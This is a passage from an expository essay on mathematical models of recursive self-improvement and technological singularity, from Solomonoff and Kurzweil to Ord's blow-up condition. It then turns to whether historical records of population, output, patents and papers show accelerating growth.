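*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* generalises the calculation by multiplying the elasticities along each feedback loop and adding the results to get the total exponent. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency yields only 0.5 per cent more useful research labour, then with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the loop through AI labour contributes 0.3 instead of 0.6, and p falls from 1.2 to 0.9. A single low elasticity can therefore take p below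 the threshold. The elasticities can also change over time, so growth may accelerate for a while and then slow as a shortage of data, computing power or human judgement starts to matter.

### Below the threshold

Unlike a chain reaction with k below 1, research with p below 1 doesn't die out. A keeps rising without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p at ½, as in the table above, A reaches 100 in year 180, when it is growing at 1 per cent a year, whereas the exponential reaches 100 in year 46. Even with p at −1, A would keep growing as the square root of time. A constant k above 1 with rounds of constant length corresponds to p = 1, so the threshold at p = 1 is like Burtsev's higher one rather than Turing's.

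Even when r is below 1, a case for which Epoch AI borrows the word "fizzle", automation could bring one of the largest technological changes in history. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so r is 0.8, and that automation suddenly multiplies research labour by ten. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 2.5. It then falls by about 7 per cent with every doubling of A, so A has to rise ten-thousandfold before growth returns to its old rate.

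### Solomonoff's doublings

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff applied a loop of this kind to machines in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), decades before the economists did. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years.

Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose AI supplies all the labour that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to 4, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. This is the growth equation with p = 2, or Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0. The example assumes that nobody duplicates anyone's work and that ideas never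 get harder to find. Neither was true of computer chips, where progress took more and more researchers to sustain.

Solomonoff's own model has two equations. Let S be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both set at 1 to begin with. Spending at a rate R adds artificial scientists, so dS/dt = Rx. The scientists make computing cheaper, so x grows at a percentage rate proportional to S. Combining the two gives

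dS/dt = a(S² − 1)/2 + R

where a is 0.1733, the rate that corresponds to one doubling every four years. Once S is large, the squared term dominates. If R is 1, the money would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, and S becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent thus delays the singularity by only seventeen years, because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than from the money.

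Solomonoff treated the infinity as physicists usually do, as a sign that the equations break down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since the fall in cost had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold.

In an afterthought to the paper, he suggested that λ might be greater than 1 for machines. Two scientists can exchange only what they put into words, while the parts of one large machine would have access to everything in one another's memory. Multiplying the machine's capacity by n should then multiply its scientific output by much more than n. Economists assume the opposite about human researchers, and the equations don't determine which assumption is right for machines.

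### Moravec and the search for the boundary

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from a more extreme assumption than Solomonoff's, that every addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce the knowledge at a steady pace, the result is the familiar exponential improvement in computers, but if computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity.

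He thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of adding to it. So he weakened the assumption step by step to see when the singularity would vanish. The singularity persisted much longer than he had expected. It remained when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, and vanished when computing power grew in proportion to knowledge.

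Whether knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time depends on how quickly the time needed for each new unit shrinks. If the nth unit takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ..., which grows without limit, so knowledge never becomes infinite. If the nth unit takes 1/n² as long, the series adds up to about 1.64, so infinitely many units fit into less than twice the time the first one took.

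In 2003 Moravec explored growth rates between these cases. When he made growth proportional to x(1 + log x), which is only slightly faster than x alone, he got a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially) and no singularity. When he squared the logarithmic factor, the singularity returned. When he instead multiplied by the logarithm of the logarithm, and then by a further logarithm, growth got faster each time but still had no singularity.

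### Kurzweil's A log A

Kurzweil described real technological progress with a curve from this gap. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, knowledge W grows according to dW/dt = W + W ln W. He based the logarithm on the value of a network such as the Internet. When the network doubles in size, he argued, its value to each user rises but does not double. If each of n users gets a benefit proportional to log n, the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n.

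If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, this equation takes knowledge from 1 to 5.6 in year 10, to about 600 in year 20 and to nearly 200 million in year 30. Knowledge eventually overtakes any exponential but remains finite at every date, so the equation Kurzweil preferred has no mathematical singularity.

One of his reasons was that he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. But finite resources would also stop a double exponential. In the example above, W passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, by year 53. Neither kind of curve can continue forever, but that is no reason to prefer W log W to, say, W^1.1 over the next few decades.

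Kurzweil also derived a double exponential by assuming that the resources society spends on computing grow exponentially on their own. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objects that it isn't clear why those resources should grow independently of knowledge. If better technology sped up economic growth at all, and so provided more resources for computing, the model would again produce a finite-time singularity.

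Ord thinks A log A could arise naturally when its two factors have different sources. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom benefits from the work of the others in proportion to log A. But almost any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth below exponential.

### The blow-up condition

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, gives a general test for whether a growth process reaches infinity in finite time. If A grows at a positive rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity, and there is a singularity if and only if this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For a rate of 0.1A², starting from A = 1, the total is ten years. For 0.1A, every doubling adds another 6.9 years, so the total is infinite. It is also infinite for A log A, even though each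 doubling takes less time than the one before.

This test applies even when growth doesn't follow an exact formula. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proves that if growth never falls below a power law with p above 1, the blow-up comes no later than it would under that power law. Likewise, if physical limits on heat and communication keep growth below a curve whose total time is infinite, a blow-up is impossible.

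The condition depends on f(A) all the way up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither establish a singularity nor rule one out. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every time t, even though the first three months look like the start of a hyperbola.

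### Why the length of a round matters

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back immediately, but people or machines have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help with the next one. Suppose that each round takes a year and adds 0.1A² to A, starting from 1. The continuous version becomes infinite in year 10, but with yearly rounds A is only 6.1 by then. It reaches about 16,000 in year 15 and 70 trillion in year 17. Growth is still extremely fast, but A can't become infinite, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by any given date and each adds a finite amount.

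Infinity is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. A rises past every limit as the rounds accumulate.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any date, and the argument about yearly rounds applies. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds happen before some date, and A passes every level by then. Both conditions are necessary, so larger gains in each round cannot make up for generation times with no finite total. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ... years meet the Zeno condition, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ... years do not.

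Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Both start with A at 1. After four rounds, or just over two years, A has 620 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. Yet only the second loop has a singularity, about a hundred years after the start. Whether a process has a singularity can therefore have almost nothing to do with how fast it grows over a human lifetime.

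The theorem rules out a singularity if the generation time has any minimum above zero. If no round can take less than a day, at most 366 fit into a year. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. A full round of improvement may take decades when it depends on a new way to make chips, and months when it depends on a better way to train a model. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what determines its ability, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed.

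The generation time and the doubling time are easy to confuse. In the example with yearly rounds, the generation time is always a year, but the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each round brings more doublings than the last. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Progress can be fast even if there is a floor on how long each round takes. If each round took a day and improved A by 1 per cent, A would grow 38-fold in a year. Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would bring a decade of progress every year.

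### An explosion that levels off

Ord uses the floor to sketch one course an intelligence explosion might take. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten and the percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds are about as short as they can get, the growth rate stops climbing, and if each round improves A by a fixed proportion, A grows exponentially again, now at a machine's pace. Finally, A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

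A hyperbola might fit the second of these periods well, but it would stop fitting when the growth rate stopped rising, perhaps long before AI came near any limit on intelligence. The last part is an S-curve. Subtracting a term such as kA²/K from exponential growth produces this shape, because the term is negligible while A is small and stops growth when A reaches K. The power-law equation has no such term, so it can't produce a ceiling for any value of p.

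Growth could also end less smoothly. Sandberg describes a 2007 model of cities in which output rises more than in proportion to population. Growth heads toward a finite-time singularity, but the city runs short of resources first and starts to shrink unless a major innovation raises the limit. Each innovation restarts growth from a larger size, so the next must come sooner. Averaged over many cycles, growth is still faster than exponential, but it requires innovations to arrive ever faster.

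### How the choice of measure matters

All these results depend on what A measures. As with chess ratings, the same progress can be exponential on one scale and a straight line on another. Changing the scale can also change p. For example, if A grows with p = 2, then A² grows with p = 1.5. Erdil and colleagues concede that for many technologies it isn't obvious whether to put a measurement, its logarithm or its exponential into Jones's equation. They choose the one that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does.

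The singularity depends less on the choice of scale than the growth rate does. Ord notes that when A becomes infinite, log A does too, on the same date. The same is true of A². Two people who measured AI on different scales could therefore disagree about whether it was growing faster than exponentially but still agree about whether it was heading for a singularity.

This agreement breaks down if one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. Let A be the average number of tasks that a system attempts for each one it fails, and let it follow the p = 2 column of the table. A starts at 1, so the system fails every time. In year 5 it is 2, so the system succeeds half the time. The success rate is 90 per cent in year 9, 99 per cent in year 9.9 and 100 per cent in year 10. A becomes infinite in year 10 without anything physically impossible happening, because the failure rate has only fallen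 by ten percentage points a year until it reached zero.

Physicists met a similar problem with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the event horizon as well as at the centre. They took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came only from the choice of coordinates. Ord warns that the time horizon, one of the most popular measures of AI progress, could produce the same illusion. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. It is similar to the average time between failures, so if it became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. An increase in the length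 of tasks it can complete is also unlikely to cause the shorter rounds that a real singularity needs.

The opposite mistake, missing a singularity, is also possible. A bounded score, such as the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, can never show one, because it slows down near the top of its range however fast the model's underlying ability is growing.

### Using the models

Sandberg observes that economists have usually picked equations that avoid explosive growth, which they consider unrealistic. He cites a 2007 argument that only p = 1 is plausible, because knowledge would become infinite at a future date if p were above 1 and would have started from nothing at a definite date in the past if p were below 1. Sandberg replies that a growth model does not have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity predicts the orbits of planets very well, even though it also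 produces infinities at zero distance.

This is also the best answer to Hut's objection that singularities are flaws in a model. The infinity shows that the growth equation must fail before the blow-up date, but the equation may be accurate until shortly before then. In the p = 2 example, the equation could fail a month before that date, and A would still have risen more than a hundredfold.

The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting dates. They show that the outcome might depend entirely on whether λ is larger than β, and that a floor on generation times matters more to a singularity than the size of each improvement. But researchers have to estimate these quantities from data, and the data are poor. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort made Jones's equation fit the record of progress significantly better than setting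 λ to zero, which assumes that effort has no effect.

Past trends may not help much either. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that people design AI until it matches them, and that AI then designs itself. While people design AI, their intelligence is constant and AI improves exponentially, whatever value p has later. If AI is doubling every eighteen months when it takes over its own design, the singularity follows 2.2 years later for p = 2 and about 22 years later for p = 1.1, and it never comes if growth follows A log A. The exponential record before the takeover is the same in all three cases. Kendiukhov suggests that the change may be more gradual, because AI could start to speed up its own development before it matches people at everything. In that case, growth would outpace the exponential trend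 before the takeover, and measuring the difference would give the first real evidence about p.

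## Whether human knowledge has grown ever faster

Kendiukhov's example shows that a few years of steady exponential progress are compatible with almost any value of p. A record of several thousand years should be more informative, and both believers in the Singularity and their critics appeal to one, but they first have to find something in it that measures knowledge.

### What to count

If researchers could identify and date every idea, acceleration would be fairly easy to detect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many ideas an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from a steady pace. If each idea raises the rate at which later ideas arrive by 1 per cent, and the observer knows both this figure and the starting rate, about 70 ideas are enough to keep the risk of error to 5 per cent. In practice nobody can observe ideas directly,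 so historians and economists count what ideas leave behind.

Papers and patents are the most direct traces of new knowledge. But a paper can contain a great discovery or nothing new, and universities that reward people for publishing will get more papers whether or not they get more knowledge. Patents leave out most of science and every invention that a company keeps secret, and the number of patents also changes when patent law does.

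Population and economic output are less direct measures of knowledge, but the series go back much further. Population can stand for knowledge only while better technology feeds more people instead of making the same number richer. Output per head also rises when people build more machines or work longer hours. Economists subtract those contributions to get productivity, which is closer to knowledge, though it also includes measurement errors and leaves out anything without a price, such as a theorem. Lists of milestones take account of importance, but only as their compilers judge it. No series measures understanding, which is probably what most people mean by knowledge.

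For each series, the test is whether its percentage growth rate has risen.

### Papers and patents

While teaching in Singapore, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price stacked old volumes of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in ten-year piles and noticed that the heights of the piles followed an exponential curve. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he reported about ten scientific journals around 1750, 100 around 1800, 1,000 around 1850 and 10,000 by 1900. That is a tenfold rise every fifty years, or a doubling every fifteen.

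This growth was very fast, but it didn't accelerate, because the doubling time stayed the same. Price thought it would more likely level off in an S-curve, because science was growing much faster than the population, and if that continued, there would eventually be more scientists than people. He also estimated that the number of important discoveries doubled only about every twenty years, so a growing share of the literature was unimportant.

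Later counts differ on whether the doubling time was fixed. In *Growth Rates of Modern Science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2015) dated the works that recent papers cite. They found growth of under 1 per cent a year before the middle of the eighteenth century, 2 to 3 per cent up to the years between the world wars, and 8 to 9 per cent after that. These rates suggest strong acceleration, though the method undercounts early work because people seldom cite very old papers. In 2021 they and a colleague counted publications directly in four databases. They found average growth of 4.1 per cent a year, a doubling every seventeen years, with faster and slower periods that followed industrialisation and war.

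Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) report in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that the number of American patents rose very rapidly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since. They also counted the codes that classify patents by type of technology. The number of codes rose linearly until 1980, so its percentage growth rate was falling. The number of patents therefore grew much faster than the number of types of technology.

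Such data can even suggest a decline. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, cites the physicist Jonathan Huebner's argument that innovation has been declining since the second half of the nineteenth century. Huebner divided innovations and patents by population, so a world with twice as many people and 50 per cent more inventions would count as less innovative, even though it was adding to its knowledge faster.

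### The population curve that ended in November 2026

The best-known evidence for acceleration is a paper about population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Fruit flies in a bottle get in one another's way as their numbers rise, so their growth slows. People can talk to one another and cooperate, and the three of them guessed that a larger human population might therefore grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, and fitted the result to the data:

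N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years. This is the growth equation with p very close to 2, so each doubling takes about half the time left before the blow-up. The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7 per cent. N becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's birthday was also 13 November, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out.

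The equation seemed unusually reliable. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last data point.

The curve matched the population well for three decades. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, the population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. It then quickly fell behind. The curve reaches 6.9 billion in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion people, and 27 billion in 2020, when there were under 8 billion. The date has now passed with a population of about 8.3 billion.

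The slowdown showed in the growth rate much earlier than in the total. The curve implies annual population growth of 1.5 per cent in 1960, 3 per cent in 1994 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate was above the curve in the 1960s, when it peaked at a little over 2 per cent, and then fell to about 1 per cent by 2020. Because population had first risen above the curve, it did not drop below it until about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

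In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains why the prediction failed. Population had grown fast because sanitation, better food and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive. Death rates can fall only so far, and parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive. The boom was therefore a single transition, though this could not be seen from two thousand years of population totals.

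### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), links population to the growth of knowledge by combining two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that through most of history better technology increased the population until each person was about as poor as before.

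Suppose, for example, that land is fixed and that doubling the number of farmers raises the harvest by only 59 per cent. If technology doubles, the land can then support eight times as many people at the old standard of living. If the percentage growth rate of technology is also proportional to the number of people, so is that of population, and growth accelerates, again with p = 2.

Kremer's population figures go back a million years. DeLong (1998) used them and gives totals from which one can calculate the growth rates. The last row of the table below adds the present population.

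| Period | Population at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 million | 0.03% | 2,500 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 million | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 million | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 million | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 0.72 to 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 140 years |
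| 1850–1900 | 1.2 to 1.8 billion | 0.8% | 85 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 to 2.5 billion | 0.7% | 105 years |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 to 6 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1998–2026 | 6 to 8.3 billion | 1.2% | 60 years |

Growth clearly accelerated over the whole period up to the 1960s, but not smoothly. In the first millennium AD it was only a third as fast as in the thousand years before, although there were far more people to have ideas.

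Kremer's second test is more interesting because the curve alone can't show that ideas were the cause. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world and from one another. If people produce technology, the regions that started with the most people should have advanced the furthest by the time European ships arrived, and they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This is weak evidence because there were so few regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. But the test doesn't depend on estimates of world population in 5000 BC.

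Most of the other evidence depends on such estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that the economist Angus Maddison's widely used series draws heavily on a single source for everything before 1500, McEvedy and Jones's 1978 population atlas. The main alternative, DeLong's, uses Kremer's population figures. Studies may therefore agree about the distant past only because they rely on the same guesses.

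### Sudden jumps or a smooth curve

A growth rate can rise continuously or in a few abrupt jumps with steady growth between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits world output over two million years with three exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, world output multiplied by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the mode before. The growth rate is constant within a mode and rises only when a new mode takes over.

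On this view, two centuries of steady industrial growth are little evidence of whether another jump is coming. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps and found that a new mode of growth might appear within a century and double the world economy in a matter of days. He called the evidence weak, and it rests on only two transitions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a passage in which he says the conclusion depends on taking the sequence of modes seriously and on the next transition resembling the old ones.

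His model has a singularity only if the jumps continue forever. Each mode lasts for a few hundredfold growth, which takes eight or nine doublings, so a mode that doubles a hundred times faster also ends about a hundred times sooner. An endless series of such modes would fit into a finite time, which meets Ord's Zeno condition.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the most careful version of the smooth curve. His *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) models world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 with an equation in which the growth rate depends on the level of output and on random shocks. The effects of these shocks carry forward, so a plague or an early invention of the wheel can shift the later path of output by centuries. Earlier studies mostly fitted a fixed curve and treated each departure from it as a separate error.

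His best estimate is that the growth rate rises as output to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This corresponds to p = 1.55, well above the threshold of 1. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, output reaches infinity in a median year of 1527. In those that start from the world economy of 2019, the median year is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way. The probability that output never reaches infinity in those simulations is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ if the equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt.

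Roodman tested the equation himself and describes the result in a plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). For each of several dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward, and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model were right, the results for different dates should be scattered evenly across the simulated range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90 per cent of the simulated paths, and the last four data points, from 1990 on, were all low. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than smooth acceleration would predict, and has been slower in recent decades. On Roodman's line to 2047, the world economy should have been growing by about 6.4 per cent a year in 2019. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7 per cent a year.

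His series also contains less information than its length suggests. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly population multiplied by a fixed income. The first figure, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC, is four million people at $400 each. Roodman and Kremer therefore fit curves to nearly the same numbers for most of the period.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a review that started a long debate, Ben Garfinkel disputed the smooth curve. He doubted that one equation with a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of such varied history. He thought it most likely that growth was irregular within each era, under a rough ceiling that rose from one era to the next. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was exactly proportional to output, as in Kremer's model, while a weaker dependence would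 still lead to a singularity. But Roodman conceded that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no better than an informal argument. He also thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, all of them in the past.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil argues for a much longer acceleration, from the origin of life to the personal computer. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plots, on logarithmic axes, how long ago each milestone happened against how long the next one took to follow. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards zero near the present. To answer the charge that he had picked the events, he made the same plot from fifteen lists by other people and got a similar result. He takes this as evidence for a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolution, first biological and then technological, uses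 the products of each stage to build the next one faster.

The fifteen lists do not remove the problem, because their compilers may share a habit of recalling recent events in more detail. Suppose someone lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they lie on a straight line that ends today. Someone with the same habit who made a list in 1500 would have found a singularity in about 1500.

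Bellina and colleagues fitted hyperbolas to two well-known lists of this kind, which run from the formation of the Milky Way to modern times, and got blow-up dates of 2029 and 2027. Both dates are suspiciously close to when the lists were made, as we would expect from the habit. The first fit also implies about five new milestones between 2005 and the end of 2026, each supposedly comparable to the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared. This prediction can't be proved wrong without a rule for what counts as a milestone, because an enthusiast could name five advances in AI and biology that a sceptic could reject.

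Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism in which new things arise as combinations of existing ones, so the possibilities multiply as the stock grows. However, as in the earlier example with yearly rounds, growth in their model becomes infinite only if time is continuous. They also warn against using their fitted values for long-term prediction.

Theodore Modis, who compiled one set of milestones, drew the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. Lahoz-Beltra reports his argument that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve, so milestones should become less frequent. This rule is too general to settle the matter, since an S-curve can climb for a very long time before it levels off. The broad direction of Kurzweil's chart is safe enough, because people clearly invented more in the past three centuries than between 9000 and 8700 BC. But the chart is poor evidence about how fast invention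 is speeding up now.

There is some evidence that progress had slowed in much of ordinary life by 2005. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book that year and has reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He could download shelves of books in minutes, but his review copy took six weeks to reach Australia by post, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. He thought people who worked with computers were mistaking the pace of their own field for the pace of technology in general.

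### Two centuries of steady growth

The strongest evidence against continuing acceleration comes from the richest countries, which have the best data. American output per head has grown at a steady rate since 1820, averaging 1.7 per cent a year. World output accelerated for much of that time, partly because population grew faster and partly because more countries began to industrialise.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains both why growth accelerated for so long and why it later held steady. Before the modern era, technology led to more output, which led to more people, who had more ideas. In the demographic transition, richer families had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people and the feedback loop broke. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI could reverse it, because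 money could then buy more researchers without anyone having to raise and educate them.

Meanwhile, each researcher seems to achieve less. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) measured research effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, or roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Their clearest case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as many researchers as at the start. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had roughly halved. Progress per researcher had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every thirteen years.

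These figures don't rule out acceleration, which depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly technology improves. For chips, progress per researcher fell by about 7 per cent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 per cent, so β was about 0.2. If λ is 1, r is about 5. That would put a field far above the threshold of 1 if better chips supplied its research labour in proportion to their improvement. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, which makes r only about a third.

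Roodman replies more generally that growth can accelerate even while returns to research fall, provided that output feeds back into everything that research and production need. In one of his examples, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in the first generation. If reinvestment doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice as much labour, capital and skill works with technology that is twice as good. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, which triples each input and raises output ninefold.

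In Kremer's farming model, such a loop can keep growth accelerating even as progress gets harder. If λ is 1 and β is 2, r is ½, and a fixed number of researchers would achieve less and less. Each doubling of technology makes further progress four times harder but brings eight times as many people to work on it, so growth still accelerates. If β is 3, the two effects cancel, and growth is exponential. The American figure would be right at this boundary if population still responded to technology as it did in Kremer's model. Population no longer responds that way, so Roodman's reply is a better explanation of the past than a reason to expect acceleration now.

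Roodman adds that economists have no equally natural theory of why growth in the leading countries has been so steady. Standard models produce steady growth because they assume that technology improves at a constant rate. The best alternative explanation is that the number of researchers grows exponentially, but Roodman objects that American population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s without slowing growth per head. Bloom's figures partly resolve this objection, because they show that research effort kept rising as a larger share of people went into research. That share can't rise forever, so unless something else begins to supply research labour, growth is more likely to slow than to speed up.

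The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers had begun to do so. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that fast progress in computing can speed up the whole economy only if computers readily replace other things. Otherwise, as they get cheaper, they account for a smaller share of spending, and whatever they can't replace holds growth back. If they do replace other things, several changes should follow:

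- information and computing take a growing share of the economy;
- owners of capital receive a growing share of income;
- productivity growth rises.

Most of his tests on American data came out negative, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income had been rising, but at the recent pace it would take roughly a century to reach the level he associated with a singularity. His data predate AI systems that could do much research, so the tests don't measure how those systems have since affected the economy.

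### More results without more understanding

The number of papers, the series Price started with, has changed the most since then. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. arXiv said in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. That is growth of about 41 per cent a year, compared with under 5 per cent for a doubling every fifteen years. From 1 October, as a stopgap in response to AI, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education.

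Measured by the number of papers, this is real acceleration. But arXiv's moderators had also noticed more "thin papers of narrow scope", and an easier way to write papers would raise the number even if discoveries came no faster. The cap will also distort the count from now on, since authors may combine results or post them elsewhere.

AI has also produced major results, so not all of the growth is padding. Li and colleagues describe 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that OpenAI released on 6 October. The manuscripts fell into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use the release to show why counting manuscripts is not the same as counting ideas, since somebody still has to check a result, understand it and put it to use.

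Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists had made a broader version of this point in September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Solving problems used to be a good proxy because a person who solved a hard one had usually understood something new and could teach it to others. AI can now produce a proof without anyone gaining that understanding.

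Whether this counts against the Singularity depends on how one defines it. Good's loop doesn't require human understanding. A theorem that no person follows still adds to the chain reaction if another machine can build on it, and machines can rely on computer-checked proofs without a human referee. On Vinge's account, a growing stock of correct results that experts can't follow would be a sign that the horizon was near. But if knowledge means what people understand, even a large number of unread proofs adds very little to it, and people don't have twice as much time to read as they had in 2024.

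### Which series are still accelerating

| Series | Period of acceleration | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| World population | From the start of farming to the 1960s, with long pauses | Growth rate has halved |
| World output | From the start of farming to about 1970, in a smooth curve or in jumps | Slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts |
| Output per head in the richest countries | Around the Industrial Revolution | Roughly steady, with far more research effort |
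| American patents | Before about 1860 | Exponential |
| Scientific papers | Disputed; Price found a fixed doubling time | arXiv submissions doubled in the two years to September 2026 |
| Milestones | Depends on who makes the list | No agreed way to tell |

As far as population and output can measure it, human knowledge grew ever faster over the ten thousand years up to the middle of the twentieth century. None of the long data series has continued to accelerate since about 1970. Growth in the number of papers has accelerated recently, but paper counts are the measure that AI can inflate most easily.

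However, these series would be slow to show a new acceleration. A participant in the debate on Garfinkel's review imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. While it is only 1 per cent of output, it adds half a percentage point to annual growth, which economists could easily put down to a good year. Three to seven years later, it makes up a tenth of output and adds about five points, and a year or two after that it adds about ten. Growth in world output could therefore look as steady as it has for decades until shortly before it jumps. Any new acceleration should be visible much sooner in the work that AI is automating first.

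## Whether AI research could speed itself up

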